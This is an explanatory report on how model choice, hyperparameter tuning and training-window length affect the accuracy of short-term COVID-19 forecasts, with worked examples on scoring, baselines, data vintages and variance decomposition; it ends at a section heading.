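# How model choice, hyperparameter tuning and training-window length affect epidemic forecast accuracy

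## What goes into a short-term epidemic forecast

A short-term epidemic forecast predicts how many cases, hospital admissions or deaths a place will report over the next few weeks, usually one to four. Forecasters must decide which model to use, how carefully to tune its hyperparameters (the settings chosen before the model is fitted), and how much past data to fit it to. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Quantitative Analysis of COVID-19 Forecasting Models*, compared these three decisions on data from five US states. They ranked the decisions by their effect on accuracy, with model choice first, the length of past data second and tuning third. This ranking comes from a single study and needs testing.

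### Targets, horizons and users

A forecast predicts what will happen without assuming a particular condition, so anyone can later check it against the reported count. A scenario projection describes what would happen under some assumption, for instance that schools close in a given month. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction. It describes the Hub, a public archive that a University of Massachusetts laboratory and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) opened in April 2020. More than 90 teams submitted time-stamped forecasts to it.

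The forecast origin is the date on which the forecaster makes the prediction. The forecast may use only data available by then, which excludes later corrections to earlier figures as well as data for later days. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) report in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* that on 24 November 2020, 22,000 cases from previous weeks were added to the Polish record. A forecast with an earlier origin must leave out those additional cases.

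The horizon is the time from the origin to the date being predicted. A "7-day" forecast and a "one week ahead" forecast are rather different tasks. Zhao and colleagues forecast daily counts of new cases and deaths for each of the next 7 or 28 days. The Hub's main case and death targets were weekly totals, running from Sunday to Saturday. If a team submitted between Tuesday 6 October and Monday 12 October 2020, its one-week-ahead death forecast was for the week ending Saturday 17 October, which was 5 to 11 days after submission. A daily model also has to reproduce the weekend dip in reporting, which does not show up in weekly totals.

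Hospitals and health departments are the main users of short-term epidemic forecasts. According to CDC's *Behind the Model*, an explainer on its forecasting work, forecasts of new cases helped officials time interventions and allocate medical resources during the pandemic, while forecasts of admissions informed decisions about staffing, supplies and scheduling elective operations. *EpiBeds* (2021) describes a model of hospital and critical-care beds in England. Its output, together with other groups' work, informed the National Health Service about coming demand. Some people also used case forecasts to judge their own risks.

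CDC stopped posting COVID-19 case forecasts in December 2021, after surges in which far too many reported counts fell outside the forecasts' prediction intervals (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*). It now publishes forecasts of hospital admissions and emergency visits. For the week ending 24 October 2026, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) predicted about 3,600 admissions, with a 95% prediction interval from 2,500 to 5,800. The interval is part of the forecast because planners need to know how far off the central figure could be.

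### Why deaths lag cases

A person who dies of COVID-19 usually enters the case count well before the death count. *Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19* gives the typical intervals. Symptoms tend to appear within 6 days of exposure. Death follows an average of 15 days after symptoms begin at ages 18 to 64, and 12 days at 65 and over. Reporting the death takes about another week. The time from first symptoms to a reported death varies widely and can reach six weeks.

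National counts show the same delays. In England in spring 2020, deaths peaked on 9 April by date of occurrence and on 22 April by date of report, according to *Nowcasting COVID‐19 deaths in England by age and region*, so reporting delays alone moved the peak by 13 days. For Germany, *Exploring COVID-19 Daily Records of Diagnosed Cases and Fatalities* compared the curves of cumulative cases and cumulative deaths at different delays and found the closest match at 13 days. That estimate is rough, because two curves that can only rise will correlate at almost any delay, and 12 days fitted nearly as well.

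The lag between infection and reported death helps forecasters. Most of the people whose deaths will be reported in the coming week are already ill, and many are already in the case count. This advantage has mostly gone at 28 days, which is about the average time from infection to a reported death. There is less warning of new cases, because they depend on infections that are happening now or have yet to happen. In Bracher and colleagues' study of autumn 2020, several models beat a naive forecast of "same as last week" for deaths up to three or four weeks ahead, but almost none did so meaningfully for cases beyond one or two weeks. The success with deaths was partly luck, because German deaths rose fairly steadily throughout the ten-week study, and a flat forecast is easy to beat when numbers are rising steadily. However, case reports give earlier notice of a change in transmission, which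 is why Lopez and colleagues regard case forecasts as potentially more useful for action.

### The model families

**Statistical models** extend patterns in the series itself, without any account of how infection spreads. The standard example is the seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average, or SARIMA. It predicts each day's count from the counts of preceding days, from the counts on the same weekday in preceding weeks, and from its own recent errors:

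$$w_t=(1-B^s)^D\,(1-B)^d\,y_t,\qquad \Phi_P(B^s)\,\phi_p(B)\,w_t=\Theta_Q(B^s)\,\theta_q(B)\,\varepsilon_t$$

The symbols are as follows.

- $y_t$ is the count on day $t$, often after a transformation that steadies its variance, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random error with mean zero.
- $B$ is the backshift operator, which moves a series back by one day: $By_t=y_{t-1}$ and $B^7y_t=y_{t-7}$.
- $s$ is the length of the season. For daily COVID-19 counts it is 7, for the weekly rhythm of reporting.
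- $\phi_p(B)=1-\phi_1B-\dots-\phi_pB^p$ holds the weights on the last $p$ days. $\Phi_P(B^s)=1-\Phi_1B^s-\dots-\Phi_PB^{Ps}$ does the same for the last $P$ seasons.
- $\theta_q(B)=1+\theta_1B+\dots+\theta_qB^q$ holds the weights on the last $q$ errors, and $\Theta_Q(B^s)=1+\Theta_1B^s+\dots+\Theta_QB^{Qs}$ those on errors one to $Q$ seasons back.
- $d$ and $D$ count how often the modeller replaces the series by its differences, from one day to the next ($d$) or from one week to the next ($D$). The differenced series is $w_t$.

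Differencing removes trend and seasonality, so the remaining terms are fitted to a more stable series. Florida State University's course notes show that one seasonal difference removes a repeating cycle and reduces a straight-line trend to a constant. If cases follow a fixed weekly pattern and grow by 5 a day, each day's count is 35 higher than the count a week earlier.

**Mechanistic models** start from transmission. The compartmental kind divides the population into groups and moves people between them at set rates. In the SEIR model, people pass from susceptible ($S$) to exposed ($E$), meaning infected but not yet infectious, then to infectious ($I$) and finally to recovered ($R$):

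$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\frac{R_0SI}{t_{\text{inf}}},\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=\frac{R_0SI}{t_{\text{inf}}}-\frac{E}{t_{\text{inc}}},\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{E}{t_{\text{inc}}}-\frac{I}{t_{\text{inf}}},\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{I}{t_{\text{inf}}}$$

Each compartment's letter stands for its share of the population, and $t$ is time in days. The basic reproduction number, $R_0$, is the number of people whom one infectious person infects when everyone is susceptible. It is unrelated to the compartment $R$. The average time spent in the exposed group is $t_{\text{inc}}$, and the average infectious period is $t_{\text{inf}}$. $S$ and $I$ are multiplied because new infections arise from contact between the two groups. The epidemic grows while $R_0S$ exceeds 1.

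Zhao and colleagues used SEIR-HCD, which extends SEIR with compartments for hospital ($H$), critical care ($C$) and death ($D$, unrelated to the $D$ of SARIMA). At the end of the infectious period, a share $\beta$ recovers and the rest enter hospital. A share $\gamma$ of hospital patients moves on to critical care, where a share $\delta$ dies and the survivors return to the hospital compartment. The average stays in hospital and critical care, $t_{\text{hosp}}$ and $t_{\text{crt}}$, determine how quickly patients move between compartments. The model's structure therefore produces the delay between infections and deaths, whereas SARIMA run on deaths alone uses no case data. The model is weak when $R_0$ has a single fixed value, because growth then slows only as susceptible people run out. If a lockdown halves contacts, the forecast stays too high until someone refits the model.

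**Machine-learning models** learn a flexible function from many examples. *Inter-Series Attention Model for COVID-19 Forecasting* (Jin, Wang and Yan, 2020) presents ACTS, a neural network that forecasts cases in one region by finding other regions that have already had a similar trend. The paper's example is Santa Barbara County, California, where cases rose in mid-June 2020 much as they had in Mexico 11 days earlier, though at a different scale.

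ACTS first splits every region's series into a slow trend and a remainder. It takes the cumulative sum of the latest 7 or 14 days of the target region's remainder and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, so that a county and a country are comparable. The network turns this stretch into a short list of numbers and scores its similarity to earlier stretches from all regions. The scores are converted into weights that sum to one. The forecast is the weighted average of what happened after each earlier stretch, scaled back to the target region and added to a straight-line extension of its trend. ACTS uses only earlier stretches for which the subsequent data were already available at the forecast origin.

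**Semi-mechanistic models** use some epidemiological assumptions and estimate the rest from data. EpiNow2, one of the models that Bracher and colleagues evaluated, estimates how the reproduction number has changed over time without dividing the population into compartments. It projects infections from the latest estimate, then uses known delays to convert them into reported cases or deaths.

### Parameters and hyperparameters

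A parameter is a number that the model estimates from the training data. A hyperparameter is a setting that the modeller fixes before fitting starts. Both are easiest to see on a small example. Suppose that a town has 120 days of case counts and that the forecast origin is day 120, a Monday. The numbers are invented, and the last nine are these:

| Day | 112 | 113 | 114 | 115 | 116 | 117 | 118 | 119 | 120 |
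|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | Sun | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Mon |
| Cases | 100 | 200 | 220 | 230 | 240 | 230 | 150 | 120 | 240 |

The forecaster picks a SARIMA model with $p=1$, $D=1$, $s=7$ and all other orders at zero. Those choices are hyperparameters. They shrink the two equations to

$$y_t-y_{t-7}=\phi_1\,(y_{t-1}-y_{t-8})+\varepsilon_t$$

Each day's excess over the same weekday a week earlier is a fraction $\phi_1$ of the previous day's excess, plus noise. Suppose fitting the model gives the parameter $\phi_1$ a value of 0.8. Day 120 had 40 more cases than day 113, so the model predicts that day 121 will have 0.8 × 40 = 32 more than day 114, or 252 cases. Repeating the step up to day 127, a horizon of 7 days, gives 248 cases.

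If the forecaster had set $p=2$, the equation would have a second weight, $\phi_2$, on the excess from two days ago. Tuning means trying such alternatives and keeping the one that forecasts best on past data.

In ACTS the parameters are the network's weights and the smoothing coefficients of the trend, while the hyperparameters include the network's size, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of training steps. The division is less clear in compartmental models. In *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, Rama, Li and colleagues (2026) took the infectious period for London's first COVID-19 wave, 2.5 days, from the literature and estimated $R_0$ and the delay in reporting deaths. Zhao and colleagues used an optimiser to estimate all eight quantities of SEIR-HCD from the data, including the infectious period,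 but listed them as hyperparameters. They are parameters by the definitions used here, so for SEIR-HCD, one of the three models in that study, the "tuning" effect includes what would normally be called fitting.

### Training window and look-back input

The town's forecaster also had to choose the training window, the stretch of days used to fit the model. Suppose it was the last eight weeks, days 65 to 120. Each instance of the equation above needs a count from eight days earlier, so those 56 counts yield 48 instances, and $\phi_1=0.8$ fits them best.

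The look-back input is the set of recent observations the fitted model uses to produce one forecast. Here it is the last eight days, days 113 to 120, and its length stays the same whether the training window covers two months or two years. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time. The fitted values are again invented.

| Setting | Training window | Look-back input | Fitted parameters | Forecast, day 121 | Forecast, day 127 |
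|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ($p=1$) | days 65–120 | 8 days | $\phi_1=0.8$ | 252 | 248 |
| Longer training window | days 1–120 | 8 days | $\phi_1=0.5$ | 240 | 240 |
| One more lag ($p=2$) | days 65–120 | 9 days | $\phi_1=0.6$, $\phi_2=0.3$ | 250 | 260 |

With the longer window, the model takes the same recent counts as input but has learned from older data that an excess fades quickly, so its forecast returns sooner to last week's level. With the extra lag, the training data stay the same and the model uses one more day of counts as input. Look-back length is therefore a hyperparameter, or follows from one, whereas the training window is a choice about data. On day 121, the look-back input moves forward by a day even if nobody refits the model, while the training window moves only with a refit.

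This description fits other model families less well. A compartmental model has no separate look-back input. Its forecast starts from the estimated state of the compartments at the forecast origin, so past data affect the forecast only through the fit. ACTS compares the latest 7 or 14 days of a region's data with a library of older stretches, so it uses the full history both to train the weights and as the library.

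Papers often call both lengths "window size", and more specific names can also mislead. Rama and colleagues use "look-back window" for the data to which they fit their models, by default everything up to the forecast origin. This report calls that a training window. Jin and colleagues' "segment length" of 7 or 14 days is a look-back input. A finding that "a 14-day window works best" could mean that a model should be trained on only two weeks of data, or that it should be trained on a whole year and take the latest two weeks as input for each forecast.

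## Setting up a test that can separate the three effects

To learn how much the model, the tuning and the training window each affect accuracy, a researcher changes them, forecasts again and compares the errors. The gains are often small, so a modest flaw in the comparison can hide an effect or create a false one. Before attributing a gain to any of these choices, the researcher has to settle on a score and a baseline, repeat the forecasts from many past dates, and keep the data used to choose a configuration separate from the data used to judge it.

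### Choosing a score

Four common scores each summarize a set of point forecasts as one number. Here, $y_i$ is a reported count, $\hat y_i$ is its forecast and $n$ is the number of forecasts.

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat y_i-y_i|,\qquad \text{MAPE}=\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\hat y_i-y_i|}{y_i}$$

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{(\hat y_1-y_1)^2+\dots+(\hat y_n-y_n)^2}{n}},\qquad \text{RMSLE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\ln(\hat y_i+1)-\ln(y_i+1)\bigr)^2}$$

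The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, in cases or deaths. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by the reported count before averaging. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the misses before averaging, so one large miss raises the RMSE more than several small ones with the same total. The root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE) is the RMSE of the logarithms of the forecast and reported counts, with 1 added to each count first so that zero has a logarithm.

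Suppose two models forecast next week's cases in four towns. The numbers are invented.

| Town | Reported | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 150 | 150 | 190 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 240 |
| 4 | 250 | 100 | 290 |
| **MAE** | | 37.5 | 40 |
| **MAPE** | | 15% | 25.7% |
| **RMSE** | | 75 | 40 |
| **RMSLE** | | 0.46 | 0.24 |

Model P is exactly right three times and 150 cases too low once, so its MAE is 150 ÷ 4 = 37.5. Its RMSE is the square root of 150² ÷ 4, which is 75. Model Q is always 40 cases too high, so its MAE and RMSE are both 40. P has the lower MAE and MAPE, and Q has the lower RMSE and RMSLE. An official who can move staff between towns cares about the total error and might prefer P. One who fears that a single town will run out of beds should prefer Q.

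MAPE also tends to favour models that forecast low, because a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any percentage. It is undefined when the reported count is zero, as daily deaths in a small state often are. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a tutorial on evaluation mistakes, criticises papers at leading machine-learning conferences for still using MAPE on series for which it is plainly unsuitable. It also criticises comparisons on MAE in which only the proposed model was trained to minimise absolute error and all its rivals were trained to minimise squared error. Part of the winner's lead then comes from the training target, which would be an uncontrolled fourth factor in a test of model choice, tuning and window length.

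None of these scores takes account of how uncertain a forecast was. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out the weighted interval score (WIS), which the COVID-19 forecast hubs adopted. It starts from the score of a single prediction interval running from $l$ to $u$, which should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$:

$$\text{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

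The first term is the interval's width. The other two are penalties for an outcome below or above it, and they are steeper for intervals that claim more certainty. The WIS combines $K$ such intervals with the miss of the median forecast, $m$:

$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Model Q's forecast for town 4 had a median of 290, and the reported count was 250. Suppose that its 50% interval ran from 260 to 320 and its 80% interval from 230 to 350. The 50% interval is 60 wide, and the count fell 10 below it. With $\alpha=0.5$, the penalty is 4 × 10 = 40, so the interval scores 60 + 40 = 100. The 80% interval contained the count, so its score is its width, 120. The WIS is (½ × 40 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.1 × 120) ÷ 2.5 = 22.8.

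Suppose a rival had a closer median, 280, but much narrower intervals (275 to 285 and 270 to 290). Its WIS is (½ × 30 + 0.25 × 110 + 0.1 × 220) ÷ 2.5 = 25.8, which is worse despite its smaller absolute error. In Bracher and colleagues' study of Germany and Poland, a model called MOCOS-agent1 showed the same pattern for Polish cases two weeks ahead. Its mean absolute error was 31,610, against 36,338 for the average of the competing forecasts, but its WIS was worse, at 24,976 against 23,598. Only three of its nine 95% intervals contained the reported count.

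The hubs collect eleven prediction intervals, from 10% to 98%. With no intervals, the WIS reduces to the absolute error, so both are in units of cases or deaths.

Earlier influenza competitions used the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. It ignores how close the rest of the forecast was to that outcome. Bracher, Ray and colleagues compare two forecasts, with means of 60 and 80, when the outcome is 190. The forecast with mean 80 has the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9), but the other has the better logarithmic score because it is more spread out and gives 190 slightly more probability. If these were forecasts of hospital beds, the one with mean 80 would have led to better preparation, since its 95th percentile was 128 beds rather than 118.

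### Counts or logarithms

WIS values grow with the counts, so large places and epidemic peaks dominate an average. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) measured this in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. For cases two weeks ahead, a tenfold higher median forecast was associated with a WIS about 7.5 times as high. They propose taking logarithms of both forecast and outcome before computing the WIS.

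The result behaves like a percentage error, and it also measures how well a model predicted the growth rate. If an epidemic grows at an average daily rate $r$ for $t$ days and the forecaster expected $\hat r$, then

$$|\ln\hat y-\ln y|=t\,|\hat r-r|.$$

Suppose cases stay flat at 100 for two weeks. One forecaster expected growth of 0.05 a day and predicted 201 cases, and another expected a decline of 0.05 a day and predicted 50. Measured in counts, the first was off by 101 and the second by 50, although both misjudged the growth rate by the same amount. On the logarithmic scale, both were off by 0.7.

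Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models in this way, using forecasts for 32 countries from March 2021 to December 2022. The models' rankings changed considerably on the averages but hardly at all on any single target. Scoring on counts penalizes a model most for predicting further growth when a wave has already peaked, while scoring on logarithms penalizes it more for missing the start of a wave, when numbers are still low. The hub's combined forecast, or ensemble, came first on both scales.

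Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, researchers have to add a constant, usually 1, before taking logarithms. The choice of constant affects the results. When Bosse and colleagues added 0.001 instead, the smallest countries received the most weight. Researchers must also transform the forecasts and observations before scoring them. Taking the logarithm of a finished WIS gives a score that is no longer proper, so forecasters can expect to do better by reporting something other than what they believe. In a simulation, overconfident models scored best on it. A researcher comparing configurations should choose one scale in advance and report results on the other as well, because a long training window might do well in the middle of a wave and badly at its start.

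### A baseline model

An MAE of 40 cases is hard to interpret without knowing the error of a trivial forecast. The hubs' baseline carries the last observed value forward. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus that uses this baseline, writes it as $Y_{t+h}=Y_t+\delta_h$. The forecaster builds the distribution of $\delta_h$ from past week-to-week changes, including each change with both a plus and a minus sign so that the median forecast stays flat.

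A last-value baseline is harder to beat than it looks. If a series moves up and down at random, the last value is the best possible forecast, and a model can beat it only by luck. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, forecast case rates in 306 US hospital regions. Their best models had a WIS about 20% below the baseline's at short horizons and about 10% below at 21 days. Plots can't replace this comparison, because a last-value forecast updated every day is the reported curve shifted one day to the right, so it looks excellent beside that curve. For daily counts, the baseline should repeat the value from the same weekday of the previous week, because otherwise every Monday's forecast will be Sunday's low count.

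The choice of baseline can determine whether a model appears to beat it. *Mind the Baseline* compared ten candidate baselines on hub data. Between 10% and 93% of influenza models beat the baseline, depending on which candidate was used, and some baselines produced quite different rankings of the models. If a researcher divides each configuration's overall mean score by the baseline's, the choice of baseline cannot change the order of configurations scored on the same targets. The order can change if the researcher computes a ratio for each place or week and then averages the ratios.

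Relative WIS is a model's WIS divided by a comparator's WIS on the same targets. When models skipped different weeks, Bosse and colleagues take each pair of models, keep only the targets that both forecast, and compute the ratio of their scores. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its ratios, where 1 is average. In the German and Polish study, Bracher and colleagues gave a model that skipped a week the worst score that any other model had received for that week, so models could not benefit from skipping difficult weeks.

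### Repeating the forecast from many origins

A forecast from a single origin tests a configuration at only one moment of the epidemic. If cases happened to be falling then, whichever option predicts decline will score best. In rolling-origin evaluation, the researcher fits the model on data up to, for example, day 120, forecasts days 121 to 148, then moves the origin forward and repeats both steps. The researcher then averages the errors across origins at each horizon. Reporting the horizons separately is best, since errors at four weeks are larger and would dominate a joint average.

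McDonald and colleagues moved the forecast origin forward daily from 9 June to 31 December 2020, refitting each time on the latest 21 days. In *SPATIALEPIBENCH*, a benchmark for models that use data from neighbouring regions, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) retrain every eight time steps on the latest 100 observations and give every model the latest 12 as look-back input. Using one training window treats all models alike, but it compares them at only that length, so a model that needs more data will do badly. Lyu and colleagues therefore also ran a check with 200 observations.

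A test of window length must specify how the window moves. A rolling window keeps a constant length, dropping the oldest day as a new one enters. An expanding window keeps a fixed start, so it might be 60 days long at the first forecast origin and 300 at the last. Using all available data is a legitimate option, but its average error mixes many lengths. All options must also be scored on the same forecast origins. A model that needs a 200-day window cannot forecast before day 200, and if a 30-day window is also scored on the chaotic first months, the comparison is between periods as much as between windows. McDonald and colleagues began at the earliest date on which they had the data to train all their models.

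Evidence grows more slowly than the number of forecast origins. With daily origins and a 28-day horizon, consecutive forecasts share 27 of their 28 target days, so their errors are closely related. Bracher, Ray and colleagues point out that the Diebold–Mariano test, the usual test for a difference between two forecasters, has no widely accepted extension for forecasts that cover many places at once.

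Data preparation can also introduce information about the future. A common way to smooth daily counts is to average each day with the three days before it and the three days after it, which puts later counts into the training data. Albrecht, Broderick and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Forecasting severe respiratory disease hospitalizations using machine learning algorithms* by averaging each day with the six days before it.

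### Using data as first reported

To keep later corrections out of a forecast, the researcher needs the vintage, meaning the data set as it stood at the forecast origin. COVIDcast, the public database described in *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*, has an "as of" feature that returns past versions. Near Charlotte, North Carolina, the recorded case rate showed a spike in October 2020, but a correction on 19 October lowered it and changed earlier values too. A model run on 18 October had to use the uncorrected values. The researcher should still score the forecast against the corrected figure, as *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) recommends, because it is the better estimate of what happened.

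McDonald and colleagues ran their experiment twice, once on vintages and once on final data. Accuracy looked up to 10% better on final data, a difference as large as their models' lead over the baseline at the longest horizons. The ranking of the models also changed. Two models that used similar signals from medical insurance claims were about equally accurate on final data, but on vintages the one whose signal needed less revision was more accurate.

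A larger case followed in 2026. Aygün and colleagues had reported in *Nature* that ERA, an AI system that writes and improves forecasting programs, beat the CDC's ensemble on COVID-19 admissions in the 2024/25 season, with a mean WIS of 25.9 against 29.1. That is an improvement of 11%. ERA's forecasts were retrospective and used corrected data, whereas the ensemble's had been made live. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the forecasts by how much the last available data point later changed:

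| Later revision of the last data point | Share of state-weeks | WIS of ERA relative to the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| over 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Where revisions barely changed the data, ERA and the ensemble performed equally well. The nine state-weeks with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the total difference. Bracher and Funk conclude that leaked information explains virtually the entire gain. They criticize the test rather than the method, and a revised version of the system led the rankings when it forecast live the following season.

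Even a correct vintage mixes older figures that have been through months of correction with recent ones that are first estimates. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, describes a remedy from economics, which is to train the model on early estimates for every date, so that the training data resemble the data from which the forecast starts. Where corrections fall mainly on recent days, most of the figures in a two-week window may still change, compared with very few in a one-year window. Testing on final data would therefore tend to make short windows look more accurate than they would be in real time.

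### Choosing on one period and scoring on another

A researcher who tries 20 hyperparameter settings and reports the lowest error has used the same data to choose a setting and to evaluate it. The remedy is to choose the setting on a validation period and score only that setting on a later test period. The same applies to choosing models and training-window lengths.

Albrecht and colleagues combined this with a rolling origin. They forecast admissions for severe respiratory infections at two Auckland hospitals, 21 days ahead, with a new origin every day. Each day, they compared how all of an algorithm's settings would have performed at every earlier origin, and used the one with the lowest average error for that day's forecast. The first forecasts, in 2014, used default settings because there was no earlier record. The search took more than 70,000 processor hours. On day 120, a procedure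 like this can only use errors from forecasts made by day 99, because later 21-day forecasts can't yet be scored in full.

Ordinary cross-validation, which assigns days to training and validation at random, is risky here because the model trains on days that come after those it has to predict. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* defends it for purely autoregressive models if the series is stable and the model's errors show no pattern. Epidemic series are rarely stable, and for unstable series the tutorial recommends keeping the data in time order. Even then, settings chosen during a quiet summer may suit flat data and fail in the autumn, because a validation period cannot reveal a change that has yet to happen.

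### Attributing the gain

The following invented MAE values are for two models, two window lengths and two levels of tuning on the test period, assuming all these precautions are in place.

| Model | Window | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | short | 100 | 96 |
| A | long | 110 | 104 |
| B | short | 130 | 115 |
| B | long | 95 | 80 |

The design with the fewest runs starts from a reference setting and changes one choice at a time. If the reference is Model A with a short window and default settings, tuning lowers the MAE from 100 to 96. Lengthening the window instead raises it to 110, and switching to Model B raises it to 130. The researcher would tune Model A and report a gain of 4 points. Repeating the process from the tuned version would find no improvement, because every single change from there raises the MAE. Yet Model B with a long window and tuned settings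 reaches 80, a gain of 20 points, which the researcher can find only by changing the model and the window together.

The ranking also depends on whether the researcher measures improvement, the gain from the best option over the reference setting, or variation, the gap between the best and worst results from changing one choice. From the reference setting used here, the improvements are 4 for tuning and 0 for both the window and the model, so tuning ranks first. The variations are 4 for tuning, 10 for the window and 30 for the model, so tuning ranks last. Starting from Model B with a long window and default settings would change the variations to 15 for tuning, 35 for the window and 15 for the model. Zhao and colleagues changed one choice at a time, so their ranking could also depend on the measure and the reference setting.

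A full grid, with every combination tested, allows averages over the other choices:

- **Model:** A averages 102.5 and B averages 105, a difference of 2.5.
- **Tuning:** default settings average 108.75 and tuned settings 98.75, a difference of 10.
- **Window:** short windows average 110.25 and long windows 97.25, a difference of 13.

Model choice now appears to matter least, yet the model with the worse average gives the best forecast. This happens because of an interaction, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on another. Lengthening the window makes Model A's forecasts 9 points worse on average and Model B's 35 points better. These effects differ by 44 points, which statisticians conventionally halve to put the figure on the same scale as the three averages above. The result, 22, is larger than any of them. This pattern would be unsurprising if Model B were a neural network with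 many weights to estimate and Model A were a small autoregression.

Functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA), a method that machine-learning researchers use to rank hyperparameters, expresses the same arithmetic as shares. It splits the error of each combination into an overall mean, a part for each choice, a part for each pair and a part for all three:

$$e(m,w,h)=\bar e+f_m+f_w+f_h+f_{mw}+f_{mh}+f_{wh}+f_{mwh}$$

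Here $m$ is the model, $w$ the window and $h$ the hyperparameter settings. In a complete and balanced grid, the variances of these parts add up to the total variance. For the table above, the model accounts for about 1% of the total, tuning for 13%, the window for 22%, the interaction of model and window for 62%, and the remaining interactions for about 3%. A single very poor combination can produce a large share without leading to a better forecast, so the best combination should appear beside these shares.

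A full grid of three models, four windows and 20 settings has 240 combinations. With 50 origins in each of five states, it requires 60,000 fits, compared with 6,250 for changing one choice at a time. Researchers often run a sample of the grid instead, train a second model to predict the error of the untested combinations, and decompose its predictions. Each model also has its own hyperparameters, such as the seasonal order in SARIMA or the learning rate in a neural network. "Tuned" therefore needs a definition that applies to every model, such as the best of 20 settings on the validation period, with the search repeated for each window.

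### How the number of options affects the result

The measured importance of a choice also depends on how many options the researcher tests. Suppose all options are equally good and their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the best of three will look 0.85 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of 20 will look 1.87 better. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 MAE points, choosing among three models seems to gain about 4 points and choosing among 20 settings about 9. Tuning then looks twice as important as the model, even though neither matters. Variation is even more sensitive to the number of options because it also includes the unluckiest one. The expected gap between best and worst is 1.69 standard deviations for three options and 3.73 for 20.

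In practice, the noise tends to be positively correlated across settings of the same model scored on the same weeks. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the apparent gain from picking the best is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.75 the gain halves, so the best of 20 related settings looks 0.93 standard deviations better than average, close to the figure for the best of three unrelated models.

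Scoring the winner on a separate test period removes this illusion, since equally good options will on average show no gain there. The results still depend on which options are included. Adding a very poor model increases the variation due to model choice, and leaving out the best window reduces the apparent value of choosing a window. The researcher should therefore fix the list in advance, fill it with options that a competent forecaster would consider, and state how many there were. A conclusion such as "model choice matters more than tuning" applies to the particular models and settings on that list.

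### Adjusting forecasts that teams submitted

Much of the evidence on epidemic forecasting comes from hubs, where teams decided for themselves which model to run and which places and weeks to forecast. Nobody assigned the options, so a raw average can reward a team for picking easy targets. In this invented example, each team submitted ten forecasts:

| | Calm weeks | Surge weeks | MAE over all ten |
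|---|---|---|---|
| Team X | 8 forecasts, MAE 12 | 2 forecasts, MAE 55 | 20.6 |
| Team Y | 2 forecasts, MAE 10 | 8 forecasts, MAE 50 | 42 |

Team X's overall error is half of Team Y's, but X's errors are about 15% higher than Y's both within calm weeks and within surges.

Regression adjustment makes this kind of comparison for many circumstances at once. A typical version models the logarithm of the score, $S$, as a sum:

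$$\ln S=\text{model family}+\text{individual model}+\text{place over time}+\text{horizon}+\text{epidemic phase}+\text{noise}$$

The terms for place, time, horizon and phase estimate how hard each target was for all models. The model-family term then estimates how much better or worse the family's members did than other models forecasting similar targets. Because the equation adds logarithms, it assumes that a good model lowers the error by the same percentage everywhere. The term for the individual model prevents one team's thousands of related forecasts from counting as thousands of independent tests of its model family.

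Difficulty varies enough to need this adjustment. McDonald and colleagues found that all their models did worse when cases were rising. *Forecastability of infectious disease time series* measures how predictable each series is and found that the COVID-19 ensemble had a lower WIS on the more predictable series in both seasons studied. *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* adjusted for difficulty when comparing 47 European models, and most of the apparent difference between model families disappeared.

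The method needs data in which different models forecast under the same conditions and train on windows of similar length. If only mechanistic models forecast a surge, the regression can separate the effect of the model family from that of the surge only by extrapolating. If every team with a neural network trains on all available data and every team with a SARIMA model trains on the last two months, no adjustment can separate the effect of the model from that of the window. Skilled teams may also choose better models and tune them more carefully, which makes the effect of the model look larger than it is. Tuning is the hardest of the three choices to study this way, because a hub's archive contains the forecasts that teams submitted but not the settings they tried and rejected.

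## The COVID-19 study that varied all three choices

Zhao and colleagues varied the model, the hyperparameters and the training window on the same COVID-19 data, so the three effects can be compared. Model choice had the largest effect on forecast accuracy in every comparison they report, followed by window length and then tuning. However, the experiment is small, and several of its details affect how far this ranking can be trusted.

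### Data, models and options

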